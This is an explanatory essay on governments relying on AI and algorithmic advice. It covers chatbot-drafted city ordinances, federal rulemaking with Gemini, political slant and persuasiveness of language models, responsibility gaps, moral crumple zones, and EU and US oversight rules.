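The harder question is who decided the details. *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, a column in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, distinguishes between delegating the wording of a law and delegating the decision. Setting a fee, a minimum distance or an official's powers is a political decision, even if it takes up only one line of a draft. Another Kingsland ordinance required small homes to be at least 152 metres (500 feet) from existing single-family developments, and Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. When Hsieh asked him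 for the reasons behind part of a resolution suspending apartment construction, Spell said Hsieh would have to ask GPT.

### Federal rules in thirty days

National agencies have lawyers and specialists that Kingsland lacks, but they are also under pressure to write faster. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. It based this on department records and interviews with six employees. The department regulates aircraft safety, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

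At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. The general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said a rule should go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't need them to be very good. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

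Staff objected that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and past court decisions, and that mistakes could kill people. The document Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The presenter expected staff to catch invented facts, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Outside experts were less hostile to the technology, and some told ProPublica that it could save time as a closely supervised research assistant.

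The US Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its final decision. Courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argued that an agency can't meet these duties by proofreading a model's output. Ascher works for a legal advocacy group that opposes the plan, and he acknowledged that no court had tested the argument.

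Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues more narrowly that an agency relying on AI has to explain and justify that choice of method, as agencies have long had to do for other methods. That seems manageable for software that sorts data. It is harder for a language model because, as The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out, the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. An agency might therefore never know that a model's training data had led the model to favour something Congress did not want the agency to consider.

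An agency's procedures can also weaken human review of AI recommendations. According to a second Notice & Comment article, the federal housing department and the consumer finance regulator used an AI tool called SweetREX in reviewing regulations. Staff had to treat its recommendations as presumptively correct and justify any disagreement in writing. This gives them the same incentive to agree as caseworkers who have to explain only their overrides of a risk score, but here it affects national rules.

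In June 2026, The Regulatory Review still considered it unclear whether and how agencies might rely on AI in regulatory decisions. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that AI could make those decisions harder to explain and defend.

A court did rule in May on a different use of AI. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up to cut spending, had used ChatGPT to search for humanities grants related in any way to diversity, equity and inclusion, then picked grants to cancel. A federal judge ordered the government to reinstate more than 1,400 of them, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). She found that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection (Bloomberg Government's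 *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*) and that DOGE had no authority to make them (PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026)). ChatGPT may have sorted some grants wrongly, but a more accurate search would not have made the cancellations lawful, because the criterion people had chosen was itself unlawful.

### Whose priorities?

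If an official doesn't specify how to weigh competing priorities, a language model's answer will still favour some over others. Researchers first tried to identify these preferences by giving models multiple-choice political questionnaires, and the results mostly placed the models left of centre. In 2024, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that this method is unreliable, because models gave different answers when they could reply freely.

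Later studies used more natural questions. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. On most questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw. In the same year, Röttger and other colleagues tested ten models with realistic writing requests and found very similar biases across them. On some issues, all ten were closer to Democratic voters' views than to Republican voters' views.

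A reply that people see as left-leaning can still be correct, since the evidence on a question may favour one party's position. Neither these studies nor the developers' rules on political balance described earlier predict how a current model will compare two bus routes in Birmingham or Kingsland, where American party politics may be irrelevant.

Similarity between models is a problem even if their average position is moderate. Suppose 200 cities choose between plans like A and B. If each council sets its own weight for time, some will choose A and others B, and residents can compare the results. If all 200 follow models that implicitly give time a weight of 0.6, they will all choose A, and residents will have no results from B to compare with their own.

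### A persuasive adviser

The more persuasive an adviser is, the less an official can infer from finding its argument convincing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Suppose half of the proposals that reach an official are sound. With an ordinary adviser, she finds 90% of the sound ones convincing and 40% of the unsound ones. If a proposal convinces her, the chance that it is sound is

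0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%

A more persuasive adviser might convince her of 95% of the sound proposals and 80% of the unsound ones. The chance that a convincing proposal is sound then falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. She feels just as sure as before, but she can now barely tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

Persuasive AI also gives officials more to check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. The models persuaded people largely by filling their replies with factual claims, and the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. At five minutes per claim, a reply with 25 claims takes about two hours to check, and few officials will spend that long on a reply that took ten seconds to produce.

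An adviser can persuade people of something true, so persuasion isn't harmful in itself. The flattering chatbot described earlier even moved people away from their first leanings. These experiments tested members of the public, mostly in single conversations. An official with colleagues, opponents and several weeks to decide may be harder to persuade, but Kingsland's backflow ordinance shows that officials don't always use the time they have. An official can ask a colleague who hasn't read the AI's argument to make the case against the proposal.

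### The case for using AI

Speed is the most obvious benefit. Complex federal rules take months or years, and people can be hurt while an outdated safety rule remains in force. But drafting is only part of that time. If a rule takes 18 months and drafting takes three, even instant drafting saves only a sixth of the time. To finish in 30 days, an agency would also have to cut the time for gathering evidence and consulting engineers. Kingsland had a draft of its data centre ordinance in under a minute but had no ordinance in place by May.

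AI can also help officials use more evidence. A proposed federal rule may attract hundreds of thousands of comments, more than a small team can read. Software can group identical letters and pick out comments that raise new points, but it may put an important comment in the wrong pile. If staff read 300 randomly chosen comments from the pile marked as repetitive and find no mistakes, the error rate could still be about 1%, since a sample that size would then contain no mistakes about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a pile of 500,000, that would be 5,000 misfiled comments. One comment from an engineer who has found a flaw in the rule may matter more than all the identical letters, so staff should search separately for comments from people with relevant expertise.

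Small governments may have the most to gain. In Mableton, Georgia, 60 employees serve nearly 80,000 residents. *Mableton is leading AI integration with trust at the center* (Owens, 2026) reports that eight out of ten permit applications used to arrive incomplete, and that software now tells applicants what is missing before they submit. Staff can also look up how the city treated similar plots of land in past decades. Owens is Mableton's mayor and has an interest in presenting it well, but these are sensible uses to start with because an applicant can see at once whether a signature is missing, and an official can check a summary against the old zoning file.

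However, small governments also have the fewest people to check a draft. KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'* (2026) reports that Centralia, Missouri, now requires its staff to verify anything AI generates for their work, and can dismiss employees who break their supervisors' rules on using AI. This rule is a good start, but it won't give a clerk the knowledge to recognise a wrong water fee.

Consistency is an advantage when a policy should treat similar cases alike. A person drafting fees may forget what she decided months earlier, whereas software can compare every new fee with the old ones. But Lael Keiser, a professor of public affairs, told KBIA that individuals' mistakes are usually isolated, while a mistake by an AI model can affect many people quickly. The Regulatory Review recounts that in Arkansas, software that assessed disabled people's needs cut an amputee's home care because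 the patient had no "foot problems". The same rule would have produced the same error for every similar patient.

### The case for elected decision-makers

In Fulton County, Georgia, Commissioner Dana Barrett accused colleagues of using AI to write four resolutions. "We didn't elect the AI," she said, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?*. Her colleague Marvin Arrington Jr. neither confirmed nor denied using it. He replied that elected officials have always relied on staff, lawyers and templates, and that technology doesn't cast a vote. He also pointed out that Barrett had based her accusation on an AI detection tool, whose results are also algorithmic advice and may be wrong.

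Arrington is right that elected officials rarely write every word they vote on, but whether they have decided the contested points matters more. People who agree on every fact about plans A and B may still disagree about the weight, and no one has expertise that entitles them to settle it for everyone else. Elections give residents a say in who chooses the weight and let them vote that person out if they dislike the choice, though elections don't reveal the correct weight either.

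Elections give voters little control over small decisions. Few people in Kingsland will base their vote on a $25 registration fee, and no election would have revealed that the fee was a mistake. Day to day, the public controls officials mostly by requiring them to give reasons in public. At a hearing, a resident can ask why small homes must be 500 feet from other houses. She can dispute an answer about noise or traffic, but an official who can only say that the chatbot suggested the number hasn't given her a reason she can dispute.

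The best reply to this is that human policy-making is often badly reasoned too. Australia's Robodebt scheme went ahead despite warnings from government lawyers, and West Midlands Police were looking for evidence to support a ban. Officials can also invent respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. The Regulatory Review accepts that courts can't see into officials' minds, so they check whether an agency followed proper procedures. It argues against extending the same tolerance to AI, because governments can't avoid human decision-makers but can choose whether to use a model. Human officials also swear an oath and can become whistleblowers.

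That answer is only partly convincing. Freedom of information laws also apply to chatbot logs, at least in Washington State, and Spell's transcripts show more about how Kingsland made its laws than most officials' files would. They record each request and each "yes" to the minute, though not why the model proposed a particular fee. It is also fairer to compare a chatbot with the process a city has now than with an ideal one. If a council would otherwise copy another county's ordinance without reading it, a chatbot that lists the ordinance's gaps could improve the result.

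Poor human reasoning is therefore a good reason to use AI to check facts, find similar policies and criticise drafts, but not to let it decide how much each goal should count. If a council puts access for people without cars ahead of shorter travel times, others may dislike that choice, but it isn't a reasoning error.

Barrett wants a committee to review and debate any text drafted with AI, and Arrington is preparing his own rules, so they at least agree that Fulton County needs rules. A county could require every draft to list its fees, distances and new powers, along with which official chose each one and why. In Kingsland, the water superintendent would have seen the $25 annual charge as a separate question on such a list and could have answered it before the council voted.

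## Who is responsible when a decision follows an algorithm's advice?

ChatGPT drafted the Kingsland ordinance with the mistaken $25 charge, the city manager accepted the draft, the water superintendent read it and the council passed it. Each of these people could say that someone else was responsible. Responsibility is hard to assign partly because "Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things: who caused the outcome, who is to blame for it, who is legally liable for it, and who has to account for it.

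Suppose a grid operator opens a breaker on a program's advice, and a hospital loses power because the program had used a faulty sensor reading. Many people helped cause the outage, including the operator, the programmer who left out a check on the sensor and the manager who postponed its maintenance. The operator is to blame only if she acted badly given what she knew and could do. The grid company may owe the hospital compensation even if nobody acted badly, because some laws and contracts don't require fault. It may also have to explain the outage to a regulator, even if it owes no compensation.

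### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if she knew, or could have found out, what she was doing and had enough control to act differently. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician's command helped cause the loss, but he isn't to blame, because he could neither see the hole nor stop the vehicle in time.

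Algorithmic advice can weaken two conditions for responsibility, knowledge and control. An official who sees only a score doesn't know which facts produced it. She also has less control if her agency expects her to follow the score unless she can justify a different decision in writing.

However, advice doesn't excuse everyone who follows it. West Midlands Police could have found out within a minute that the football match in their report had never taken place, so their ignorance was itself a failing. Advice can also add to blame, because an operator who ignores a clear warning can't claim she wasn't warned.

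People who expect more blame for a failed override than for following bad advice have a reason to follow advice they doubt. Let q be the probability that the advice is wrong, B_follow the blame for following wrong advice, and B_override the blame for rejecting right advice. An official who wants to avoid blame will override only when

q > B_override / (B_follow + B_override)

If an official gets three times as much blame for a failed override as for following bad advice, she can limit her expected blame by waiting until she is 75% sure the advice is wrong before overriding it. But if the two errors do equal harm to the public, she should override as soon as she is more than 50% sure. Between those two levels, she protects herself by following advice that is probably wrong. A manager who wants better decisions therefore has to ask for reasons whether the official follows the advice or overrides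 it, and judge those reasons by what she could have known at the time.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that with some machines, nobody meets the conditions for blame. Normally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as its manual describes, because she can learn from the manual what to expect. If the machine is defective, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning during use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do. If it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame anyone for these errors, and called the result a responsibility gap.

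One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can show that the learning method was sound and would reduce waiting times overall, and the building's manager only switched the system on.

Matthias argued that having an expert check each decision is not enough, because people often build such machines for situations where checking is impossible. He described a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to verify every diagnosis, he said, nobody would need the program.

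His argument applies less well to many advisory tools. The risk score that Wisconsin's judges saw follows fixed rules and uses nine facts, so its owners can work out in advance what it will recommend for any defendant. Software that stops learning before its release can still be hard to understand, but its makers can test the version that people will use. When software only advises, a person still makes the decision, although she may not have enough information to make it well.

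Critics of Matthias also object that the people who design, buy and deploy a system remain answerable for it, even if they can't foresee a particular error. Suppose an agency uses software to flag benefit claims, and tests show that it wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants. If 10,000 honest people apply, the agency should expect to flag about 200 of them. It can't know in advance which ones, but it chose to accept that number and can plan how to find and compensate them.

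Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings, but thought that responsibility for a particular failure could not be determined from a statistic about average performance. He was right that such a statistic doesn't make anyone blameworthy for that failure. But someone can still owe the victim an explanation and compensation, and can be to blame for using the system at all if its known error rate was too high.

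He also mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Courts can order compensation without finding anyone at fault. A new EU directive on defective products, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, applies this principle to software, including AI. A person injured by a defective program won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as those from a wrongly refused loan.

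Responsibility is still hard to assign when many people have each made a small contribution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that assigning it gets harder as systems become more complex. Before the agency starts using the software, it can reduce this problem by naming one person who answers for the data, one for the threshold that triggers a flag and one for the decision to keep using the software.

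### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when there is a gap in responsibility, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

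Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and shut down pumps that the reactor needed. Two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but so had the designers of the control room and the managers who had tolerated recurring faults in the plant's filters.

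Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle to the oncoming air became so steep that the computer classed the sensor readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but the ones on this aircraft had not yet been replaced.

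American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish notes that US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying. In her view, regulators and manufacturers treat automation as safer than people until something goes wrong, and then expect a person to rescue the situation at the last moment.

Her argument is mostly about how the press and the public assign blame, and she left theories of legal liability to others. It also doesn't show that operators are blameless. Prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash and not Uber, but the operator had been streaming a video when her job was to watch the road. It is still a mistake to consider only the operator's failure and ignore what others did to make it likely.

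The nearest person doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a widely reported accident. An organisation is therefore less likely to blame the wrong person if it keeps good records and checks them before naming a culprit.

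### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers want designers to prevent both problems before an accident. They use the term "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explained why a person's presence is not enough. The person might only press a button whenever a light comes on, or might understand the button but not what the system can do. They proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

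Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people behind it, so it would behave differently if the facts were different in a way that mattered. One example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Robodebt fails the same test because it calculated the same debt for anyone with the same annual income and the same fortnightly reports, whether or not the person owed anything.

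Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. She need not be in control at the moment of an accident. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely, but he is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The same could happen if a software company knew that its demand forecasts fail on public holidays, but the grid company's managers, who answer for blackouts, did not.

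These conditions don't guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it and be fully to blame. The tracking condition also doesn't settle whose reasons count. A scheduling program may respond perfectly to a railway manager's wish to save money but not to a passenger's need for a step-free platform.

### When a human decision costs lives

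Meaningful control doesn't require a person to approve every action. Engineers who set a protective relay can understand it and answer for it, and the grid is safer because nobody has to approve each disconnection.

The same applies to advice when software performs better alone. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive at hospitals with strokes. Doctors working alone miss 10% of the strokes, a program misses 4%, and doctors who can override the program miss 7%. Giving doctors the final say would mean 300 more missed strokes than letting the program decide. In experiments, people working with AI have often scored between people alone and AI alone. A hospital that insists on a doctor's decision so that there is someone to blame would be harming patients.

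But the program's lower error rate has to hold for the hospital's own patients, including the unusual ones, and someone must notice if it rises. If it does hold, the hospital can let the program decide and still name a doctor who is responsible for its use, with compensation for patients it harms. For decisions such as whom to jail, accuracy is a smaller part of what matters, because people also disagree about which errors are worse and want someone to hear their side.

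### Is it legitimate to be ruled by an algorithm?

Even if an agency compensates people for every error, they may object that it has no right to decide about them in this way. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, a paper from 2016, used "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do in public decisions. His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in the process and understand it.
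2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.

If both are true, growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. Danaher thinks results matter as well as procedure, so a large gain in accuracy could justify some loss of understanding. He worries that governments may adopt systems one at a time, for good practical reasons, until nobody can follow how they work together.

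The central question is how much people need to understand. If a program picks taxpayers for an audit, Danaher thinks they should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses. He doesn't expect them to follow every line of code, but he thinks it isn't enough to tell them that the program finds likely tax evaders.

He doubted human review would solve the problem. Reviewers can't examine a program that nobody can interpret, and if only a few experts can interpret it, citizens and courts have to take the experts' word. He also considered giving citizens drugs or implants to improve their thinking, devices to record officials, or their own AI assistants, but thought none would be enough by itself.

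The loss of understanding that concerns Danaher is often avoidable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a simple model did almost as well as the complex ones, so an agency in that position could choose it and lose very little accuracy. This is a better reply to Danaher than saying that government was hard to understand before it used algorithms. Danaher accepts that people already rely on experts, but thinks this is a compromise to improve on. Danaher's argument is strongest where no simple model comes close to the accuracy of the complex ones. An agency in that case has to show that the gain in accuracy is large enough to justify a process that people can't examine.

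### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, reject or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

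Parasuraman and Manzey found that telling people to be careful doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. A company that adds a warning to the screen and a slide to the training course might think it has complied, but it still wouldn't know how many wrong recommendations its staff accept.

The act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The act's introduction describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to work, such as one that monitors water pressure. A tool like TenneT's, which recommends switching plans, may therefore not count. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle rules. The list also covers eligibility for public benefits, credit scores and several uses in policing and the courts, but not a chatbot that drafts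 a city's ordinances.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes human oversight among the postponed duties.

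Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

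Because of the word "solely", an organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities have said that token approval doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023, a Dutch appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part when the company blocked several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud.

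The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned a different way of avoiding it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, saying that the details were a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision. The bank didn't know how the score worked.

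The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with a poor score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no one who could explain it. In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of her poor credit rating. It said that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but that showing how much different personal data would have changed the result might be.

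Courts will find it harder to tell whether an official draws strongly on a score when her decisions only sometimes match it. In the Wisconsin trial, judges usually made the decision the tool recommended even when they hadn't seen its score. So a court would need to know how often her decisions would have been different without the score.

### Rules for American federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, replacing one from the previous administration. The current memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Having a person approve the output doesn't by itself exempt a system from the rules.

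Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it, arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system. However, a senior official in each agency can waive a requirement.

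The rules come from a memorandum, which a later administration can replace as easily as this one did. They also don't bind states, counties or private companies, so they don't cover most of the judges and hotline workers who use risk scores.

### Can people do what these rules ask?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight sets of official guidance, and ten documents on two controversial American risk tools, including Allegheny County's. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that staff may depart from the software's advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

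He found two flaws. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect, such as notice and correct wrong advice. Second, this means that requiring human oversight helps keep a faulty algorithm in use if the agency can answer every complaint by saying that a person makes the final decision. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

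Green would move most of the oversight from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. He thinks an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy should not be used, however much human review it gets. The agency would also need evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. It would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

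An agency could collect some of this evidence by testing staff on past cases for which it knows the right answer. Suppose staff reject 35% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. In real use, the software makes 10,000 yes/no recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. At the same rates, staff would correct 175 of those and accept 325, but they would also reject 950 of the 9,500 right ones. They would make 1,275 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if they accepted every recommendation.

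The best reply to Green is that people oversee algorithms well in some conditions, and that advance approval can't replace their oversight. Allegheny's hotline workers and the experienced quiz players caught many errors using records or knowledge that didn't come from the software. A council approving a child protection tool can't know what a hotline worker will later learn about a particular family.

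His proposal could also protect bad decisions that people already make. If an agency has to prove that a new tool improves matters but never has to test its existing process, it may keep a worse process. Some evidence is also available only once a tool is in use, as Kentucky learned when its judges largely ignored a tool's recommendations to release people. A limited trial that ends on a set date unless the agency can show good results would provide this evidence without committing the agency to the tool.

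These objections call for changes to Green's proposal more than they refute it, since he would allow human oversight wherever evidence supports it. The AI Act already covers part of what he proposes. It requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before they first use it and to describe how they will oversee it, except for systems in energy and road traffic. But it doesn't require them to show that the overseers catch errors, or to put the system to a public vote.

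### What a responsible person needs

Before an organisation can fairly hold someone responsible for following or rejecting an algorithm's advice, it has to make sure the conditions for blame are met. That person needs the authority and time to control the decision, the information and skill to understand it, and a record to account for it. The person affected by the decision also needs a way to challenge it.

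| Requirement | What it means in practice | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can reject the advice without asking permission or risking her job | Only overrides need a supervisor's signature |
| Time | She can finish a proper check before the decision is due | The caseload allows less time than a check takes |
| Information | She has evidence that doesn't come from the software | The screen shows a score and nothing else |
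| Skill | She could make the decision without the software, and practises doing so | Nobody hired since the software arrived has worked without it |
| Record of reasons | The file shows the advice, her decision and why she made it | The agency can't say what the screen displayed that day |
| Route of appeal | Someone with the power to change the decision hears the person it affects | The appeal goes back to the same score |

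If one of these is missing, more of the responsibility for the resulting error falls on whoever failed to provide it. A manager who gives an official three minutes for a check that takes 20 can't fairly blame her for missing a mistake in the file. The official still has to use the three minutes properly and tell someone that they aren't enough.

Records need to cover accepted advice as well as overrides, but they needn't be long. A note such as "Advice followed; sensor reading matches the second gauge" shows that the operator checked. In an emergency, she can act first and write down her reasons afterwards, with the program's output saved automatically.

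Appeals can uncover facts that neither the official nor the software had, but few people appeal. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 200 people appeal and 100 of them win. The agency may have made more than 100 mistakes, because many people don't know they can appeal, can't afford to, or assume the computer must be right. If it rechecks 200 of the other 9,800 decisions, chosen at random, and finds ten mistakes, it should expect about 490 in all 9,800. The agency made those decisions too, so it should look for the people affected rather than wait for them to complain.
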